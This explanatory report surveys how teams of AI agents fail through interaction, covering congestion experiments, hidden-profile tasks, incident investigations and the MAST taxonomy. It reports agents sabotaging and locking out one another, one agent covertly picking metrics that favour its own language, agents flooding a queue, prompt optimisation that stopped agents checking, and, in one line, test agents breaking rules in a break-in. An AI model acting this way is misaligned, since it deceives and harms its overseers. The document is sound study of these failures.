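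Finding an error is also different from fixing it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own work detected more errors than any other reviewers in the study, but the final answers were not significantly more accurate. The models also wrongly rejected 35% of their own correct answers.

Repeating a review can add more false alarms than real findings. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round raised the number of real errors found from 2.64 to 3.03 per document and the number of false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47. According to the paper, a reviewer told to find new errors will invent some once the easy ones are gone.

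Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a pipeline, running from a researcher to an analyst to a forecaster, that produced an opinion from almost no evidence. When asked whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would win a game by at least eight points, it answered 25%. The four other arrangements they tested had no evidence and answered 50%. The Bills did win by at least eight points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that once the earlier stages have written any analysis, the forecaster has to commit to a view, and nobody has checked that the analysis rests on real evidence. But this is one of three questions they picked because the arrangements disagreed most. Over all 100 questions, the pipeline had the best score of the five.

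### What helps, and by how much

Giving each check a named owner deals with both unowned checks and reduced effort. In the three-checker example, assigning each checker its own third cuts the share of errors that get through from 34% to 10% without any extra reading. In Malenfant's experiment, the closest measurement with language models, the checking agent's share of the reward was raised from just below the cost of checking to just above it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never checking to always checking, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from checking 14.8% of the time to 100%.

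Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final output against the user's original task, as well as checking each agent's part. This is sensible, but they report no measured effect. Judging a system only by its final results can also lead its agents to stop checking. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompt of the model Muse Spark 1.1, with the game's overall score as the target. The team's success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% of cases to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and a further change reduced it to zero. Another method rewarded each check for the difference it made to the outcome, and the models then kept checking regardless of the pattern.

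The largest improvements came from structured handoffs. Barrak compared pipelines with and without them in 24 combinations of models and question sets. Accuracy rose in 17, stayed the same in two and fell in five. The biggest gain was 36 percentage points and the biggest loss was 2.3. Barrak did not test which part of the handoff affected accuracy. These pipelines cost two to three times as much to run as a single model.

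Using checkers from different companies helps less than you might expect. After allowing for accuracy and other similarities, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. This fits what Bhardwaj and colleagues found when they varied the second agent in a pipeline.

Giving a checker different evidence may matter more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identifies checkers that share the worker's information as the central difficulty, and notes that self-checking works better with outside feedback or independent questions. A second reviewer of the drug leaflet, even one built on another company's model, would have compared the draft with the same out-of-date database. A single reviewer with access to the drug company's latest dose notices could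 have caught the error.

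## What goes wrong when many similar agents share one environment?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a poor checker of the first. They also tend to make the same sensible choices, which causes trouble when they share a resource that only a few of them can use at once.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna one job each to run on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so all 16 jobs could have finished in two rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but after each round they all saw how many requests each server had received and rejected. All 12 groups then did the same thing:

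| Round | Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs finished | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The last two jobs needed a fourth round. Each choice makes sense for an individual agent, because A is the bigger server, and after too many agents try A, the empty server B looks better. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. Seeing the counts slowed the group down because every agent drew the same conclusion from them.

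In another test, server A had just recovered from a breakdown, and nine agents had one round left before their deadline. The researchers showed all nine a record of a successful request at A. When the agents were copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 and also had information that a recovered server would stay up, all nine chose A in all 24 runs. Six jobs finished and server B sat idle, although the two servers together could have finished eight.

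A rule that sent every agent to B would be worse, since only two jobs would finish. Copies that receive the same prompt and follow the same fixed rule all choose the same server, but random choice can spread them across both. If each of the nine agents independently chose A with probability 3/4, about 7.4 jobs would finish on average.

### Fifty drivers and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini each choose one of two identical roads for a daily commute. If a share p of the drivers take a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80p minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and the average trip across both roads is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes.

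Fifty drivers who each tossed a coin to choose a road would average 60.8 minutes, because the split would rarely be exactly even. If each driver is still equally likely to take either road, but any two drivers' choices have a correlation of ρ, the average becomes 60 + 0.8(1 + 49ρ) minutes. That is 68.6 minutes at a correlation of 0.2 and 100 minutes when all the drivers take the same road.

In the experiment, travel times depended heavily on a message that all the drivers received each day:

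| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents still remembered their own recent trips, and nearly all of them changed roads every morning. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road day after day, and all ten groups were still in this pattern after 100 days. When 47 drivers were on one road and three on the other, a driver who switched alone would have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26.

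The caution that made these drivers pass up such a large saving shortened the average trip when fewer of them had it, which is a reason not to call the drivers faulty. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 when five agents received it and the rest received yesterday's travel times, and 95 when everybody received it.

Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may have kept them balanced across the roads. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. These results call for caution because every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

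### Identical names and a flooded queue

Anthropic found similar behaviour in other experiments it published with its pricing game in August 2026. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Programmers who share a project usually work on branches, which are separately named versions of the code. Eighteen of the agents gave their branch the same reasonable name, "mvp-game-loop", so the name could not be used to tell those branches apart.

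In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

In the queue experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that each asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. Just 22 of these programs would be enough to make that many requests in about an hour.

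Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. If a slot goes to whoever asks at the right moment, even agents built on different models would have a reason to ask more often than the others. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the number lost to the flood is unknown. A protocol rule could help, such as making each program wait a random time after a refusal. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on protocols, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

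### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents can also fail because too much of their *evidence* is the same. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each knows a different point in favour of Ben. If the points count equally, each agent's own evidence favours Ann, but their combined evidence favours Ben by four points to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

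Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

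The single-agent test rules out the possibility that the tasks were too hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate failures of interaction from failures of individual reasoning. The comparison also corresponds to the third part of the test for an interaction failure, since the same model succeeds in another arrangement. Whether the second part is met depends on what the agents were instructed to do. An agent is faulty if it was supposed to report everything relevant and withheld its fact, but it may not be if it reported the fact and was outvoted.

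Human groups have the same problem. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that they spent much more of their discussion on facts every member already knew than on facts only some members knew. Replacing copies with more varied agents therefore might not solve the problem.

Anthropic also tested the opposite weakness, in which an agent relies on four sources without knowing that one of them lies. It argues that making agents more or less trusting can't fix both problems, because a change that helps with one makes the other worse. That is plausible if the change applies equally to every source. But a model can improve at both, since Mythos 5 was the best at pooling facts and also held up much better against the liar than the Sonnet models did.

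### Three agents with contradictory orders

The agents in these experiments had compatible goals, or could at least all have done reasonably well. Anthropic also set up a case where they could not all succeed. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the shared back end of a service in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

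With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. They shut down competing programs, locked one another out, and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were left unsettled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict, and asked a human to step in.

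The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its episodes one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

The instructions were partly to blame. Each was reasonable alone, but no behaviour could have satisfied all three, so at least two of the migrations had to fail. But the agents are at fault for the sabotage, which the contradiction doesn't explain and no sensible specification would allow. The differences between models support this, because the instructions were equally contradictory for all of them.

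An arbiter with authority to choose a language would probably have prevented most of the damage, though Anthropic did not test one. So the original clash can fairly be called an interaction failure, and the escalation a series of component faults that the clash triggered.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents set up their own contest to decide between programming languages, based on which gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing agents then conceded gracefully, giving up what their own users had asked for. This may also be a fault if nobody had authorised them to settle.

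Anderson sees a difficult balance for developers. Training agents to resist pressure from other agents may make them cling harder to their own goals, while training them to defer to others may make them collude more easily.

### A town where wages stayed flat

Similar agents can also fail by all doing nothing. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a district of the Nepalese city of Pokhara, with 762 businesses and 100 language-model agents. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. The researchers tracked every rupee.

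One study compared simulated towns that differed only in how many tourists arrived over two weeks. With 12 times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices, however many tourists came.

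Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, and 13 simulated days later those agents still had 96.7% of it.

The owners probably did not depart from any specification, since they were allowed but not required to raise prices or wages. In a typical run, agents used the tool for setting prices about 18 times in 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were slow to change partly by design and that they did not test whether reminding the owners would have changed the result. Two weeks is also a short time, and many human employers would not raise pay that soon after a busy season started, although they might well offer more hours.

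Outcomes in the study depended heavily on the model that all the agents shared. When the researchers replaced Alibaba's Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy. The researchers never mixed the two models in one town, so they can't say whether a more varied population would have raised wages.

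### Would more varied agents do better?

Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than the ones in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. The experiments therefore can't show how common these failures would be among agents from many companies. A contest over one codebase or an invented hiring decision also leaves out most of the constraints agents face at work, such as managers and access controls.

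Small differences between copies of a model can be enough to reduce crowding. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the members of a group had different numbers, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out over the servers and finished more jobs than when they all had the same number. The agents chose each server about as often overall in both cases, but when their numbers differed, fewer of them chose the same server at the same time.

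Differences between agents help only if they affect what the agents decide. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes a task in which only some members of a group should take part. Agents that reasoned from a shared identifier all made the same choice, while private random numbers worked about as well as independent draws.

Using models from different companies may help less, because they often give the same wrong answer. In the road experiment, the warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more. It added only about 3 minutes to Claude's trips and 5 to Gemini's, compared with about 30 for GPT-5.4 mini. The experiment did not test a mix of models on one road.

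Copies can also specialise if the task gives them room to. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to concentrate on different kinds of flaw. They found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing as agents working separately, counting only the parts of the code that both groups searched.

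### What improved with newer models

The clearest gains are in working together on code. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with real file sharing. The games were bad with every model.

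Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on a different programming test, a team of five agents reached the same score as a single agent in half the time, but at a higher cost.

Congestion has not clearly improved. When GPT-5.4 mini agents received the warning, letting them reason before choosing a road cut the average trip from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged about 90 minutes with or without it. In the server experiment, all five models left capacity unused, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

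In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent instead used the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, they would overload it in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places. The groups were tiny, and the comparison between large and small models did not hold everything else constant. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that more sophisticated agents can improve or worsen collective outcomes, depending on the capacity per agent.

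## What have investigations of deployed systems found?

Investigators of a failure in a real system have only one run to study and often can't see all of it, while researchers who study crowded servers or roads can rerun the same agents with one thing changed. Three cases have unusually good records: the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, a decade of edits by Wikipedia's bots, and an outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025. None of these involved language models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did, and independent investigators documented it, but OpenAI was testing those agents, not deploying them, and the agents broke their rules.

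### A crash without news

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news explained the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and that Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

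Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the market events of May 6, 2010. Their September 2010 findings, listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, start with a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

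The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In a normal market, this rule spreads out a large order. Another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used the exchange's record of every trade. Over the previous three days, the market had traded an average of about 99 contracts a second. At that pace, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell everything. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes after 2:32 p.m., roughly five times as many as it would have sold at the average volume.

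Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell all day but hold little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could absorb only a small part of the order before they had to sell again, often to each other. In an early version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) called this "hot potato" trading.

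Passing a contract back and forth adds to trading volume without finding anyone who wants to keep it. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) explains that the fund's program counted this volume like any other and sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post written when the official findings came out, also interprets them as showing a feedback loop between volume and selling.

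The loop's strength depends on how often contracts are resold, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k trades within a minute, counting the first sale and every resale. If one minute's volume rises by 100 contracts, the program sells 9 more in the next minute, which adds 9k to that minute's volume, so the loop gain is 0.09k. With no resales (k = 1), the gain is 0.09 and the loop has little effect. With five trades per contract, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at about 1.8 times what it would have been without the program. Volume grows without limit only if k is above 11.

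So the loop could have made the program sell much faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. The price also fell because buyers disappeared. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, although more than half of the fund's order was still unsold at the time of the pause.

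### The fund, the fast traders and the spoofer

The regulators' staff blamed the combination of the fund's order and an already nervous market. Aldrich and colleagues found this explanation consistent with the full record of orders, and the same combination produced a crash in their simulation. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable" and says the company had made similar trades for decades. If that is right, the order can't have been enough on its own to cause the crash. The official findings make the order sound less ordinary, since it produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

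Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that a breakdown in trading between markets also contributed to the crash. Some traders normally buy futures in one market while selling the matching shares in another, which brings in buyers from elsewhere. Without that trade, the fund would have had to rely on the buyers in a single market.

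Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't significantly change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The case against these traders is that they passed contracts around and then, shortly before the pause, got rid of about 2,000 of them while prices dropped sharply. But they had traded in much the same way on the three days before the crash. On those days they made about 34% of all sales to waiting buy offers, and 55% of such sales just before the price ticked down. If their programs made the crash worse, they did so by trading as usual in a market with too few buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that the programs did, because holdings and prices affect each other and the data can't separate the two effects.

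The third suspect came to light five years later, when the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the lowest asking price, and moved them with the price so that they would rarely trade. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. At times these orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the market.

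Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to a year of home detention, and states only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

If the crash would not have happened without the spoofing, it is not an interaction failure in the strict sense, because one participant broke the rules of the market. The evidence that the crash depended on the spoofing is fairly weak. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used his spoofing program on more than 400 trading days, but Aldrich and colleagues call the crash unique in the history of American share markets. The program also cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest fall. When Aldrich and colleagues tested whether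 orders that far from the current price predict later prices, they found little or no relationship. They concede that somebody's trading program may have been monitoring the market for such orders, which nobody can now disprove.

The fund's program appears to have followed its rule. It had no price limit, like the booksellers' programs, but nobody had specified one. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of most other programs in the market. The second part of the test for an interaction failure therefore has no firm answer here, even though few crashes have been studied as much.

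### What a five-second pause does

The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next, setting off a chain of sales. The exchange's system pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% of its price at the time. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

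A pause like this stops every trader at once, so one sale can't set off the next. The exchange doesn't have to know who started the fall or whether anyone did something wrong, so the pause is useful whichever explanation of the crash is right. It can't have slowed the fund's program much directly, because five seconds without trading removes only about a twelfth of a minute's volume if trades are spread evenly. More plausibly, it gave buyers time to place orders while falling prices could not set off further sales.

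Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late just as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system labelled such trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Until then, traders who couldn't trust the prices on their screens had good reason to stay out of the market. The labels may therefore have helped the recovery, though they call this idea preliminary. The labels also appeared shortly after the pause, which may have been needed before the delays could clear.

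A pause also has to cover every trading venue in the feedback loop. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares that afternoon, but orders went to other venues that had not slowed down. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, reports that Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price 83 seconds after New York slowed trading in its shares, and that Accenture traded at one cent almost three minutes after New York did the same for its shares. The comparison makes CME Group's own pause look better, but the times are easy to check. Later that month, the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits to how far a share's price could move before trading in it paused.

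### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia to do repetitive editing, and researchers disagree about whether the conflicts between these bots count as failures. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) recorded how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Bot-On-Bot Editing Wars Raging On Wikipedia's Pages* reports that the study covered 13 language editions and that some of the conflicts ended only when one of the bots stopped operating.

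Editors call undoing an edit a *revert*. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots often reverted each other, that these exchanges were more evenly matched than those between people, and that some continued for years. According to the University of Oxford, the first revert between two bots came on average about a month after the original edit, while people often reverted each other within minutes. The university suggests that bots may be slower because they work through articles systematically and sometimes have limits on how many edits they can make.

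This looks like a clear case of interaction failure. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, said the team was surprised because the bots followed the same rules, all existed to improve the encyclopedia, and weren't competing.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated and extended the study and came to the opposite conclusion. Tsvetkova and colleagues had measured who reverted whom, how often and when. Geiger and Halfaker also asked why each bot had made its edit. They looked at cases in context, then used patterns in the *edit summaries*, the short notes that accompany edits, to classify the reverts automatically. The overwhelming majority were routine work.

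Routine work by bots could look like a fight. Suppose an article gets a new title, and a bot updates an old page that forwards readers to it. Two years later, editors restore the original title, and another bot changes the forwarding page back. The page is then the same as it was before the first bot edited it, so the data show one bot reverting the other. But both edits were correct when the bots made them, and no reader was worse off.

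Such reverts don't meet the first part of the test for an interaction failure, because the encyclopedia did not miss its goal. A count of reverts doesn't show this, because a revert counts the same whether the second bot is working against the first or keeping up with a change that people made in between.

Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and presumably had an interest in a finding that its bots rarely conflict. But he and Geiger made their code public, and a smaller study supports their finding. Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* examined four bots in 2021 and found no conflict, though some of the bots were malfunctioning, which is a component fault.

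HackerNoon's *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability*, a repost of a research review, says that some reverts between Wikipedia bots reflect disputes between their owners. Each bot may be doing what its owner wants while the article keeps changing back and forth. That could count as an interaction failure, but the fix is for the owners to settle their dispute.

### An empty address at Amazon

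Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The database runs on a large, constantly changing set of machines, so Amazon uses automation to keep its DNS entries up to date.

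AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two programs updated the service's addresses in northern Virginia. The Planner monitored the machines and regularly wrote a new plan listing where each address should lead. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one or two stopped working. Each copy picked up the latest plan and applied it to one address after another.

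Each Enactor followed two rules to avoid using old plans. Before it started, it checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. After it finished, it deleted any plans that were many generations older than its own.

Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. The table shows what happened next, with invented plan numbers:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
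|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then starts work | Has not started | 9 |
| Keeps retrying other addresses | Applies plan 50 everywhere | 50 |
| Reaches the main address and applies plan 10 | Starts deleting old plans | 10 |
| Continues its work | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The slow Enactor's check was out of date by the time it acted. When the fast Enactor deleted plan 10, the database's main address lost all its entries. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

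The database's DNS entries disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within an hour and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m., but services that depended on the database did not fully recover until the following afternoon.

Another conflict developed during the recovery. Amazon's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many machines, use a separate system that tests each machine and takes unhealthy ones out of service. That morning, new machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them. They failed the test even though nothing was wrong with them, went out of service, passed the next test, and came back. The constant switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered larger automatic removals of capacity. Engineers ended this by turning off the automatic removals, which, like the pause in Chicago,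 interrupted the loop without repairing any of the machines.

### Interaction failure or design fault?

Amazon describes the root cause as both a "latent race condition" and an "unlikely interaction" between two Enactors. A race condition is a defect in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Both descriptions are accurate, and the test for an interaction failure helps explain why.

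The system missed its goal. The failure also meets the third part of the test, because the redundancy that Amazon added for safety made it possible. A single Enactor would have finished one plan before starting the next, so no other process could have made its check out of date.

The second part, whether a component was faulty, again depends on the specification. If an Enactor's job was to check its plan before starting, retry when blocked, and clean up at the end, both Enactors did their job. The slow one failed if its job included never replacing a newer plan with an older one. Amazon's account describes the procedure but includes no separate specification, so outsiders can't settle the question from it.

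The Enactor's check was useful only if no other Enactor applied a newer plan before the first one finished, and the deletion was safe only if no Enactor was still applying an old plan. No Enactor guaranteed either of these, so the outage, like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, was a failure of Abadi and Lamport's second condition.

The outage seems best described as an interaction failure caused by a design fault in the protocol the Enactors shared. Amazon can fix the fault by changing the Enactor program, for instance by making it repeat the check at the moment it writes or refuse to delete a plan in use. But the change is needed only because several Enactors run at once. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add further protections before switching it back on.

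### What investigators can learn from one run

Investigators can often establish the order of events precisely. Amazon gives times to the minute, and the records of the 2010 crash are more precise than that. Their findings also depend on which records they use. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on completed trades, and because nearly all of Sarao's orders never traded, they could not have detected the spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues also bought data on the waiting orders, so they could test the spoofing's effect.

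Causes are harder to establish, because nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the fund or without Sarao. A simulation can show that a large order in a thin market can cause a crash of this kind, but not that it caused this one. Comparing that day with ordinary days helps a little. If a suspected trader did the same thing on hundreds of days without a crash, that behaviour was not sufficient by itself, though it may still have been necessary on the day of the crash.

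Amazon is in a better position to establish the cause, because it owns the programs and could recreate the race condition in a test. Readers of its report can't, so they have to trust the company's choice of what to call the root cause, and the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. Amazon's admission that its automation deleted a live plan is unflattering, which makes the account more believable, but no outside body checked it the way academics later checked the regulators' explanation of the crash.

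Incident reports are also a poor guide to how common these failures are. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. If two Enactors had interfered with each other and the next plan had corrected the problem a minute later, the public would probably never have heard about it. Wikipedia, by contrast, records every edit, harmful or not, so a researcher who counts the wrong kind of event can mistake thousands of harmless edits for failures. To estimate a rate, researchers need a set of runs chosen before their outcomes are known, and a definition of failure that doesn't depend on how bad the trace looks.

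## How often do teams of language-model agents fail through interaction?

Many recent studies of how teams of language models fail build on one set of 1,642 annotated traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the traces from seven open-source frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted the failures into 14 types, which make up their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three of the frameworks, MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent, imitate software teams, with roles such as programmer or tester. AppWorld and Magentic-One each have a central agent that directs specialists, and OpenManus is a general-purpose team. The researchers used the seventh, a toolkit called AG2, mainly to pair agents on maths and exam problems.

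The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The tasks came from different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank the frameworks or to estimate how often such teams fail in ordinary use. About 83% of the traces come from AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT, so the overall figures mostly describe those three.

### How the researchers labelled the traces

Six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks without a list of failure types to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They stopped when further reading produced no new types.

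Three annotators then separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, repeating this for three rounds with different traces each time. Their agreement in the final rounds reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On two frameworks not used to write the definitions, the kappa was 0.79.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the 1,642 traces, using the definitions and some worked examples. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 83% of its own labels were correct by their judgement. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns, but the counts for rare failure types could be mostly mistakes.

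An automatic annotator's labels can depend heavily on its instructions. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasoning failures of twelve single models, and one type of failure seemed to dominate throughout. When the researchers gave the annotator the same instructions as the human annotators, its agreement with them (kappa) rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on a sample of cases, and it stopped overusing that type.

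### The 14 types

The percentages in the latest version of MAST add up to 100 even though one run can have several labels, so they are shares of all failure labels, not of failed runs. The last column of the table, which is not part of MAST, shows whether a failure of that type, by its definition, needs a second party, such as another agent or a user.

| MAST's group | Type of failure | Share of labels | Needs a second party? |
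|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% | No |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | No |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% | Sometimes |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | No |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Sometimes |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% | No |
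| | Withholds information | 0.85% | Yes |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Sometimes |
| | Checks nothing or too little | 8.2% | Sometimes |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | No |

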